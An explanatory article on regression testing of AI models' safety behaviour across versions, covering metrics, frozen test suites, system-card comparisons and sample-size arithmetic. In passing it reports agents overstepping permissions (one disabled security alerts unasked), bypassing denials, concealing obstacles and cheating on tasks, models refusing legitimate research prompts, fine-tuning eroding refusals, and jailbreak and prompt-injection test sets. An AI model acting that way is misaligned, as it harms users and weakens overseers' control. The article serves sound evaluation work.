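# Regression testing for safety behavior across successive AI model versions

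## Model updates and what counts as a safety regression

Regression testing means re-running earlier tests on software after a change to check that what worked before still works. Developers of large language models apply the same idea to safety. If a model refuses in March to explain how to make a nerve agent, its June version should refuse too, even if the developer retrained it only to write better code. A safety disposition is a tendency to act safely in a class of situations, such as refusing harmful requests or staying within the permissions of a task. A safety regression is an unintended worsening of a safety disposition from one version to the next.

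### From ordinary software to language models

Regression testing has settled rules in ordinary software. NASA's *SWE-191* requirement makes the project manager responsible for demonstrating that a change has introduced no defects into previously tested software and no security vulnerabilities. The system should run at least as well as it did before the change. Re-running every test on a large system is impractical, so engineers start with a change-impact analysis, in which they trace which parts of the program the change can affect and choose tests accordingly. One technique, program slicing, lists every statement that can affect a given variable. Tests that once exposed a fault stay in the set regardless, because old faults tend to recur, and for safety-critical code NASA wants all the safety tests repeated even after a minor change.

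This procedure relies on three assumptions that don't hold for language models: the same input always gives the same output, someone can write down the right output in advance, and a change to one part of the program leaves other, identifiable parts unchanged.

A model samples each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a request now and answer the same request a minute later. Reducing the randomness does not fully prevent this. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots treat pseudo-science, researchers asked models to rate the reliability of an ethnonationalist claim. With the temperature (the setting that governs randomness) at zero, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in some runs and returned a score near 17 in others. For any one request, a tester can therefore at best estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the input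 produces the unwanted behavior, by sampling the model many times.

There is also no single correct output to compare with. A good refusal can be worded in thousands of ways, and a single sentence can determine whether a partial answer is harmless. A grader, either a person or a model, therefore has to label each response as safe or unsafe. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even among updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% made at least one formerly correct prediction wrong. A traditional test suite, in which one failed test means a bug, would therefore report a bug after nearly every release. They proposed defining each test over a slice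 of the data, such as toxic comments about politics, and letting it fail only when the rate for that slice moves past a threshold.

The loss of locality matters most for safety, because a change meant for one behavior can alter others. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), an early study of regressions in language models, pointed out that the traditional methods are infeasible for neural networks, which do not decompose into functions the way programs do. It also found regressions after the slightest changes to the training process. The weights that help a model write a sonnet also help it answer a question about poisons, and no one can reliably trace which behaviors a change to those weights will leave unaffected. NASA's strictest rule, to repeat every safety test after every change, is therefore the sensible default for language models.

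### What an update may consist of

An update may start from a new base model, a network that the developer trains from scratch to predict text. Nothing carries over from the old weights, so later training has to instil every safety disposition again. Alternatively, the developer may keep the base model and change the later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Distillation trains a smaller or cheaper model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, so the smaller or cheaper model learns to refuse only to the extent that those outputs contain refusals.

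Other updates don't change the weights. The developer may rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation, or adjust a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. Outsiders often don't learn of these changes. Ma and colleagues noted that OpenAI also replaced the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice in 2023 in a way that companies building on it could not see. The effect of such a replacement also depended on the customer's prompt, so a test result applies to a specific combination of model and prompt. Between two snapshots of that model, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a one-line instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with an instruction that included two worked examples.

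This is a reason to distinguish the model from the product. The model is the trained network, and the product is what people use, which includes the network, its system prompt, its filters and whatever else the developer has placed around it. These additions can affect whether the model refuses a request. When asked to rate the ethnonationalist claim from *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the company's website, but the same model version returned a score of 25 every time through the API. Something in the surrounding configuration, probably the system prompt, caused the different results.

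Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biological research requests, put the same 141 prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. No prompt's majority verdict changed from 4.5 to 4.6, but from 4.6 to 4.7, 23 prompts went from an answer to a refusal and none went the other way. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of open models, found that refusal behavior varied less within a model family than between families, so one snapshot represented its family reasonably well. That audit measured average rates on a collection of toxic statements. Testers can use its result to make a fair guess about the next release, but the guess can miss changes like the one from Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

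### Why training for one thing weakens another

Training aimed only at capability can weaken a model's refusals. The classic demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent it 330 harmful requests. The share of responses with the worst possible harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on only 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while its score on a general knowledge exam fell by much less, from 68.6% to 55.0%. They attribute this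 difference to a routing failure, in which the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful internally but its last layers no longer turn that signal into a refusal. In a variant with extra safety training, they copied the final-layer activations from before the fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the compliance rate back down to zero. Other accounts, reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), are broadly consistent with this explanation. They hold that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response and that it sits in a sparse set of weights.

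These experiments probably overstate the effect of a routine update. The models were small or are now old, and the main runs left out the safety examples that a careful developer would mix into the training data. When Qi and colleagues did mix some in, the 31.8% dropped to around 20%, still far above where it began. The kind of training matters too. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning in which the model earns a reward only for a checkable success, such as a correct sum or a working program. They found that safety held steady or improved on five sets of harmful requests. Their theory treats each response as following one of many possible paths, each with a probability *g* of success at the task and a probability *s* of being safe. Training multiplies the likelihood of each path by a weight *w* = exp(*g*/β), up to a common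 factor, where β sets the penalty for straying from the old model. Average safety then changes by at most |Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*]. If safety is unrelated to success at the task, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. That is plausible for arithmetic, but much less so for long autonomous jobs, where ignoring a restriction may be the quickest way to finish and the formula allows a loss of safety.

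### Four meanings of "regression"

A regression suite is a fixed set of inputs with scoring rules, which a tester runs on the old and new versions of a model. People who then report "a regression" may mean any of four things.

- Overall rate: the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils, has gone up across the whole suite.
- Category rate: the compliance rate has gone up in at least one category of harm, whatever the total has done.
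- Negative flips: there are single inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new version handles wrongly.
- Product outcome: more harm, or worse harm, reaches people from the whole product, with its filters and other safeguards in place.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, write *c* = 1 for an input that a version handles correctly and *c* = 0 otherwise. A negative flip is an input with *c*(old) = 1 and *c*(new) = 0, and the negative flip rate is the share of such inputs among those the old version handled correctly. Here, a repair is the opposite change, from *c* = 0 to *c* = 1. With *n* inputs in the suite, the change in the overall compliance rate equals (repairs − negative flips) / *n*. The overall rate can therefore stay the same despite many negative flips if there are equally many repairs.

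An invented suite of 1,000 harmful requests shows what this can look like.

| Category | Requests | Old version complied | New version complied | Negative flips | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 250 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Malware | 250 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Weapons | 250 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 250 | 5 | 25 | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 35 |

Both versions have a compliance rate of 5%, so the overall rate shows no change. The category rates show a serious regression, since compliance on self-harm rose from 2% to 10%. The verdict changed on seventy inputs, half of them for the worse, which makes the negative flip rate 35 out of 950, or 3.7%. Twelve of the seventy are in the weapons category, where the compliance rate did not change. Now suppose that the old product had no filter, and that the new one has a filter that blocks 22 of the new version's 25 harmful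 answers on self-harm and nothing else. The update is then an improvement when judged by product outcome, because users receive 28 harmful answers instead of 50, and 3 on self-harm instead of 5.

Real updates behave similarly, at least on exam questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but results on 28% of the questions changed reliably, for better or worse, and the model got worse at law. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than its predecessor but got worse at physics. Updates with small net gains can still cause many regressions. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of how to make updates compatible with earlier versions, found more negative flips where the overall gain was smaller. Regressions can also be concentrated where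 they matter. In one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues used, 42.5% of the discussions were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the regressions, so the newer models were mostly missing abuse that the older ones had caught.

Negative flips can also occur by chance. Suppose 100 requests, each with an elicitation probability of 10%, are run twice on the same model. The probability of a refusal followed by compliance is 0.9 × 0.1, so about nine requests will look like negative flips and about nine others like repairs. In Cacioli's data, a quarter of the changes seen in a single run were spurious in this way, and single runs missed 42% of the questions on which the model had reliably changed. But chance does not explain every flip. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times and found that in 63.8% of regressions the model gave the same answer every time. A flip is best understood as a rise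 in the elicitation probability of one input, and establishing it takes repeated sampling.

### Hard cases

All four definitions describe a worsening, but a worsening is a regression only if nobody intended it. Developers can easily invent an intention after the fact, so the distinction is meaningful only if they write down the planned changes before running the tests. Even then, the definitions classify some ordinary updates differently.

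#### Partial answers in place of refusals

OpenAI changed its policy in this way with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the older approach as a yes-or-no decision about the request and shows that it was brittle. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused the same question when it was worded more suspiciously. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the output instead. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal that offers a sensible alternative can still get some. The new policy forbids "meaningful facilitation" of wrongdoing but allows, for example, a broad overview of the methods car thieves use.

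OpenAI intended this change, and its policy allows the overviews, but an old suite that counts everything short of a refusal as compliance would show a severe regression. The overall rate and the rate for illicit behavior would rise, and each formerly refused question that now gets an overview would be a negative flip. This case favors the product outcome definition, because what matters is what a person can do with the answer. The other definitions also work if the grader applies the new policy to both versions' responses. An intended change can still include regressions. If one overview in fifty includes operational detail that the policy forbids, that is a regression, and a grader that only looks for refusals cannot find it. Yuan and colleagues did grade the content, on some 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and split the results by intent. In a controlled comparison, the new training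 made answers safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

#### Fewer needless refusals, slightly more harmful compliance

Developers have good reason to make models refuse less, since refusing a harmless question is a product failure. Some updates add such refusals without any benefit. The 23 new refusals in Claude Opus 4.7 were of legitimate research prompts and, according to *RefusalBench*, came with no improvement in detecting harmful ones. This is a loss for biologists, but none of the four definitions would count it as a regression. By contrast, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared eight releases, found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less by default than their predecessors. It also warned against reading harm scores without refusal rates, because a refusal automatically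 gets the lowest harm score and a model can look safe by declining everything.

Suppose an update cuts refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 1%, but raises compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 2.5%. The model now answers 20,000 more of every million harmless requests and complies with five more of every thousand harmful ones. If those five are requests for crude jokes, most people would accept the update, but hardly anyone would if they are requests for instructions for growing a pathogen. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so the example favors using the category rate, with a separate limit on how much worsening is tolerable in each category. Statisticians call such a limit a non-inferiority margin when the tester fixes it in advance. Judging the update by product outcome would allow gains to offset losses, but it requires weighing a nurse's unanswered question against a stranger's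 poisoning, and the company choosing the weights would benefit from answering more questions. The developer intended the drop in refusals but not the extra compliance with harmful requests, so any rise in that compliance beyond the margin counts as a regression even though the update achieved its purpose.

#### A weaker model behind a stronger filter

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a similar case. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. OpenAI runs these tests on the model without the product's safeguards, using deliberately difficult prompts. The share of acceptable responses fell from 85.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 80.6% for GPT-5.5 Instant on sexual content, and from 86.7% to 70.3% on gore. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic sexual material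 from reaching users. For gore, the card mentions extra protection only for users OpenAI believes may be under 18.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems, that evaluations should cover the whole system that determines how a request is answered, of which the model is one component. A simple calculation supports this view. If a model complies with a share *c* of harmful requests and a filter stops a share *d* of the resulting answers, harmful answers get through for a share *c*(1 − *d*) of those requests. An old model with *c* = 5% behind a filter with *d* = 50% lets through 2.5%, while a weaker model with *c* = 8% behind a filter with *d* = 80% lets through 1.6%.

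Product outcome is the better measure in this case for people who use that product. The bare model's category rate is better for customers who reach the same weights through an interface with different safeguards, and for the product's own users when the filter is down and 8% gets through instead of 5%. The calculation also needs the right *d*. A filter that stops 80% of harmful answers to plainly worded requests may stop far fewer when the wording is disguised, and disguised requests are often the ones that got past the model. A developer who reports only the product figure leaves outsiders unable to see that the model has become more dependent on its filter.

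#### Equally frequent failures that do more harm

A new model version can be more dangerous than the old one even if both fail on exactly the same 2% of inputs. For example, both versions might give instructions for breaking into a computer, but only the new version's instructions work. The overall failure rate and the rate in each category would be unchanged, and no input would flip between pass and fail.

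Only product outcome reflects this, and only if it accounts for severity. For a type of failure *k* whose cost *L* can reasonably be priced, such as a refund issued in error, Abbas and colleagues calculate the expected cost per request by multiplying *L* by the probability *p* of the failure. If *p* stays the same and *L* triples, the expected cost triples. For harms that can't sensibly be priced, they set a ceiling on *p* instead. The ceiling has to be lowered as the model's abilities increase, because one carried over from the old version would not detect a change in severity when *p* stays the same.

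A more capable model can also fail in a larger share of its tasks without failing more often per action, because it takes on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and reports that limited internal use of one such model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. If a model oversteps its permissions in one action out of a thousand, independently each time, it has a 1% chance of overstepping at least once in a ten-action task. A successor with the same rate per action, working through a thousand actions unattended, will overstep at least once in 63% of its tasks. A test suite of ten-action tasks would give both versions the same score.

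## Fixed test suites and how they are compared across versions

The tests in a regression suite have to stay the same, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the tests instead of the model. The suite also has to grow, because newer models fail in ways that the old tests don't cover. Developers can do both by leaving existing tests unchanged, adding new ones, and running older model versions on the new tests too.

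### From a failure to a frozen test

Many tests begin as observed failures. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes turning known failures into fixed sets of tasks with defined scoring criteria, which it tracks across model generations to find regressions. For its GPT-6.2 models, these sets cover agents that bypass an explicit denial, conceal an obstacle that kept them from finishing a task, expose sensitive data, or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. OpenAI also uses auditing agents, AI agents that search for situations where another model misbehaves. When these agents expose a gap in the suite, the company validates the finding and builds a fixed test from it.

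In one failure that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Replaying that session would show only whether a new version repeats the same mistake. A more useful test keeps the conditions that mattered, a limit on messages and the ability to change alert settings, and varies the rest, for instance by replacing Slack with e-mail. The scoring rule should name the forbidden act, in this case any alert change that the user did not request. The tester also needs a counterpart case in which the user asks the agent to silence an alert, because otherwise a version that refuses all such requests would get full marks.

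The tester then freezes the set. For a language model, this means fixing the test prompts, the system prompt, any simulated tool replies, the grader and the grader's instructions, because changing the grader can change the score even when the model stays the same. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a regression testing tool for text classifiers that stores cryptographic hashes of its test files, so that nobody can edit a test unnoticed. The tool also logs every candidate test it rejects, with the reason.

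Sorting the tests by type of harm makes it easier to compare versions later. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a separate test set for each risk, such as questions with known answers for factual errors and adversarial prompts for misuse. Zhou also notes that a new prompt template, or a new document in the collection a model consults, can change the model's behavior without any visible change to the application's code. A team should run the suite after those edits too.

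### Challenging prompts

OpenAI's main suite for harmful content, which its system cards call challenging prompts, consists of conversations modeled on difficult examples from real use. They were built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains that recent models had scored close to full marks on the older standard sets, which therefore no longer measured progress. The card also drops two sets of prompt injection tests, in which text from a website or tool contains hidden instructions, for the same reason.

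Dropping a saturated test set is questionable for regression testing. On one such set, every model that OpenAI listed in August scored between 99.8% and 100%. The set doesn't help rank those models, but it could still reveal a regression if a successor scored 95%. NASA's rule for ordinary software, to keep any test that once exposed a fault, applies here too.

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them also makes later results look better than they are. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. A single run produces about 1,000 failures, which the tester collects into a suite. When the same model answers those 1,000 prompts again, it fails on only about 100, so its score rises from 0% to 90% without any change to the model. Running the old version again on the finished suite corrects this error, but the suite still concentrates on the old version's weak points,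 so a new version with just as many weak points elsewhere will appear safer.

The GPT-6 Astra card acknowledges this effect in its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says lower refusal rates are expected for those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Including them tests whether Astra's resistance extends beyond familiar attacks, but the older models remain at a disadvantage.

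A suite of prompts that the old version failed will also mostly record repairs and detect few negative flips, because a negative flip requires an input that the old version handled correctly. The prompts start to protect against regressions one version later, once a model has learned to handle them. A suite therefore also needs many inputs that the current version already handles correctly.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a persistent regression set and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. Testers can also use fresh prompts to check whether the model has learned the persistent ones in training. If the new version gains ten points on the persistent set and none on new prompts collected in the same way, the developer has probably improved the model's performance on the persistent set and little else. After both versions have answered the fresh prompts, the tester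 can add them to the persistent set and collect new ones for the next release.

### Running old and new versions together

Evaluators need to rerun the old version of a model rather than reuse its scores from an earlier report. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant rated 86.7% of GPT-5.3 Instant's responses on gore as acceptable, and 70.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's. A later card from August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the same two models 81.2% and 60.4%. The August model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.5%, which is about 16 points above GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the same table but only about 6 points above its score in the earlier card. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally compare scores only within one table.

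The settings have to match too. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning level it offers users, because most use happens there. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the score on a test of whether an agent avoids overwriting a user's data fell from 88% for GPT-5.5 to 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, so the drop may reflect the prompts as well as the weights. Running both versions with and without the prompts would separate the two effects.

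The following table gives some of the August results as percentages of acceptable responses. The last row is for a test in which a simulated user steers a long conversation toward self-harm.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
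| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Self-harm, standard | 84.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version it replaced and reported statistically significant drops in its scores on gore, sexual content and self-harm in long conversations. In experiments with real users, OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy.

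The tables of challenging prompts give no confidence intervals, so readers have to rely on the text to learn which changes are significant. According to the text, the drop on extremism from 94.3% to 90.6% could be due to chance. All 13 extremism scores in the July and August cards are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the set has 53 conversations and that the drop would amount to two of them. In September, OpenAI published 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak set.

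Whether a model appears to have regressed also depends on which older version it is compared with. On self-harm in long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 6.6 points below the June version but 8.5 points above GPT-5.3 Instant. Both comparisons are informative, but the drop from the June version is a regression even if the model is still safer than it was a few releases ago, because OpenAI had already achieved the higher score.

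Comparing only with the immediate predecessor carries the opposite risk, that small losses add up unnoticed. In the July card, OpenAI lists gore scores for its reasoning models: 87.7% for GPT-5.2, 83.1% for GPT-5.4, 80.0% for GPT-5.5 and 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two drops, of 4.6 and 3.1 points, could each be mistaken for noise, but the loss over three updates is almost 17 points. Testers can make this kind of decline visible by also comparing each new version with an anchor version, an older version kept as a fixed reference point. OpenAI's tables contain the columns needed for this comparison, although the August card's claims about disallowed content concern only the June version.

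Renamed categories can interrupt a series of test results across model versions. In July, OpenAI merged its harassment and hate tests and renamed the violence category "gore", noting that the underlying test had not changed. When OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September, it ran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions and published the results in an appendix, which gives later models a baseline.

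Comparisons of this kind can affect what a developer releases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

### Finding the inputs that changed

Once the category rates are in, the tester looks at individual inputs. Abbas and colleagues proposed a simple statistic for this in November 2026. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* of a system chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a human or authorizing an action. The behavioral drift between two consecutive versions is

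D(*t*, *t*+1) = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

which the tester estimates as the share of the regression suite on which the outcome changed. In the invented suite of 1,000 requests in the previous section, the verdict changed on 70, so D is 7% although the compliance rate stayed at 5%. The statistic counts repairs and negative flips alike, and its purpose is to give a reviewer a list of requests to read.

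D does not reflect changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions answer a question about a medicine and only the new answer includes a lethal dose, D stays the same. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise scoring the answers separately as well.

Random variation between runs also inflates D, and a tester can measure this effect by running the old version twice and comparing the results. D measures changes only on the suite's requests, which may include a far larger share of difficult ones than ordinary traffic does. A series of small values gives limited reassurance, because ten updates that each change behavior on 2% of requests can leave a system that differs from the first version on up to 20% of them.

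*Alteron* is a tool that uses metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. For example, a typo or an extra space should not change the label of a film review, while an inserted "not" should reverse it. Hossain and colleagues updated a small text classifier three times in succession, by retraining it, distilling it into a smaller model, and quantizing it, which stores the weights with less precision. After each update, the tool measured how often the new version gave the expected label on altered inputs and flagged a regression if that rate had dropped by more than a set threshold.

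Across 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions and classed 11 as serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial changes such as typos, spacing and capital letters. In one test of logical inference, retraining raised accuracy on the original inputs from 46.5% to 72.6%. But when extra spaces were added to 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly, the original version gave the expected label for 69.1% of them and the retrained version for only 44.7%. Distillation caused the most flags, and quantization caused only one.

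These were classifiers that pick one label from a short list, so the results give little evidence of how often a chatbot regresses. The method applies to chatbots more easily. A version that refuses a harmful request should also refuse it in capitals or with a spelling mistake, and a suite with only one wording of each request would miss a new version's failure to do so. *Alteron* measures the change only on inputs that both versions handle correctly before any alteration. If the old version refuses a harmful request in its plain form and the new version complies, the comparison leaves out that request even though it is a clear negative flip. Safety testers therefore have to count such cases separately.

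### Running only part of a suite

A full run takes time and money, particularly when every input needs repeated sampling. *Alteron* has a full mode for releases and a quick mode for everyday changes, which samples a few examples of each alteration. A tester could save more by predicting which inputs will flip and running only those.

Sheng and Lu searched for such a predictor in an August 2026 study and found none that works everywhere. They examined six updates of open models on exam questions, mathematics and programming tasks. For each candidate signal, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen input that did not flip. Guessing would score 0.5. Over five updates between comparable models, the old model's low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on one set of exam questions but only 0.44 to 0.64 on one set of programming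 tasks.

Signals from the old model matter most for a partial run because they are the only ones available before the new version answers. The other signals Sheng and Lu examined, including the new model's confidence and the change in a response's probability, require running the new version on the input, so they can only reduce the amount of grading. They also miss most negative flips. In three examples where Sheng and Lu selected the riskiest 10% of inputs, the better of two signals caught between 29% and 40% of them.

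None of these tasks involved harmful requests, but a long answer about explosives is probably more like a program than a multiple-choice question, since a single line can determine whether it is right or wrong. Testers can use the signals to decide which inputs to run or read first. For quick checks between releases, a random sample from every category is safer than inputs selected by predicted risk. The whole suite should run before a release.

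### Testing a model behind someone else's API

A company that builds on another company's model may not learn when that model changes. Some providers let customers pin a version, so requests go to a dated snapshot instead of a name that the provider can reassign to a newer model. This gives the customer time to run a test suite on the successor before switching. A pin lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot, and it may not cover the filters and serving software around the weights. Product names identify versions even less reliably. In August 2026, OpenAI was serving one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and an older one under the same name in its coding tool, Codex.

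After their study of toxic comments, Ma and colleagues advised customers to test for regressions and control versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turned similar advice into a procedure. The customer writes down measurable requirements, groups test prompts by risk, and holds back an update for review if any group misses its threshold. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database tests must pass, structured output must always follow the required format, and security tests must find no violations.

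Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts with three to five runs each. Formatting changed between versions more than database and login code did. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure. Chance could explain it equally well. If Sonnet 4 made that encoding mistake in 20% of its attempts, three runs would all pass 51% of the time. The trial shows that a customer can carry out the procedure, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic changed anything.

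Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a method for this problem in *Model Equality Testing*. A customer sends the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two collections of responses could have come from the same distribution. If *x* and *x*′ are responses from the API, *y* and *y*′ are responses from the reference, and *k* measures how similar two strings are, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

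MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

The test statistic is zero when responses are as similar between the two collections as within them. A tester shuffles the responses between the collections many times and recalculates the statistic each time to see how large a value chance alone can produce. Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave responses distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights.

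A customer using a closed model has no reference copy, so they have to save responses while the model is behaving acceptably and compare later responses with those. This comparison needs no grader, so it is easy to repeat every day. It will detect a harmless change in style as readily as a loss of refusals, so a positive result is a reason to run the regression suite.

### Public trackers

Outside organizations could take over some of this work. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index built from four public test sets and one of the firm's own. The firm's set uses common adversarial techniques to test whether refusals hold. The index combines the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones. The first rate has more weight, but a model that refuses everything still cannot come first. In the same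 month Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI models, launched a public tracker of results from its own safety tests, including how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

A leaderboard of this kind ranks models against each other, and a good rank can hide a regression. Suppose the combined score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. An update lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 95% and raises the answer rate on harmless requests from 85% to 91%. The combined score rises from 93.0 to 93.7, although the model now complies with five harmful requests in a hundred instead of three.

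The cause of a change can also be hard to identify. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. If a proprietary model's score drops, the developer may have changed the weights or a filter in front of them. The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, so a regression there would not affect the score. Developers can also train on four of the five test sets, which are public.

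To use a tracker as a regression test, a customer would need results for successive versions of the same model on a frozen set of prompts, broken down by category. The test would also need repeated runs and a non-inferiority margin fixed beforehand. The operator could publish how many results flipped in each category while keeping the prompts private, so that developers could not train on them.

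## How many tests a small rise in compliance requires

The score on OpenAI's extremism test fell from 94.3% to 90.6%, but the test apparently has only 53 conversations. If those percentages were the true rates, a tester would need about 765 conversations per version to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

### The basic calculation

Suppose the old version complies with a share *p*₁ of a certain kind of harmful request, the new version complies with a share *p*₂, and each answers *n* independent prompts. An observed rate varies from sample to sample with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance deviation, is

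SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

The tester then chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. At the usual level of 5%, two-sided, the tester reports a change only if the observed difference exceeds *z*α = 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Power is the chance of detecting a change that is real. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true value one time in five, so for 80% power the true difference has to lie *z*β = 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. That means *p*₂ − *p*₁ = (*z*α + *z*β) × SE, and solving for *n* gives

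*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With these error rates the first factor is 7.85.

| Old compliance rate | New compliance rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |

In each of the three rows where the rate doubles, the old version produces about 23 failures and the new one about 47. Detecting a doubling takes around 70 failures in total, and collecting them requires more prompts when failures are rarer.

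In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applies the same arithmetic to studies of fine-tuned models that turn hostile or deceptive, where published rates are often below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Kaplan also calculated that a set of 35 harmful requests, put to two small open models, could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

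At 80% power, a tester misses one in five real regressions of the stated size, which is lenient when the failure is dangerous. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of prompts needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2% from 2,300 to 3,100. A one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, needs 1,800 prompts at 80% power. The tester has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards doubles the chance of a false alarm.

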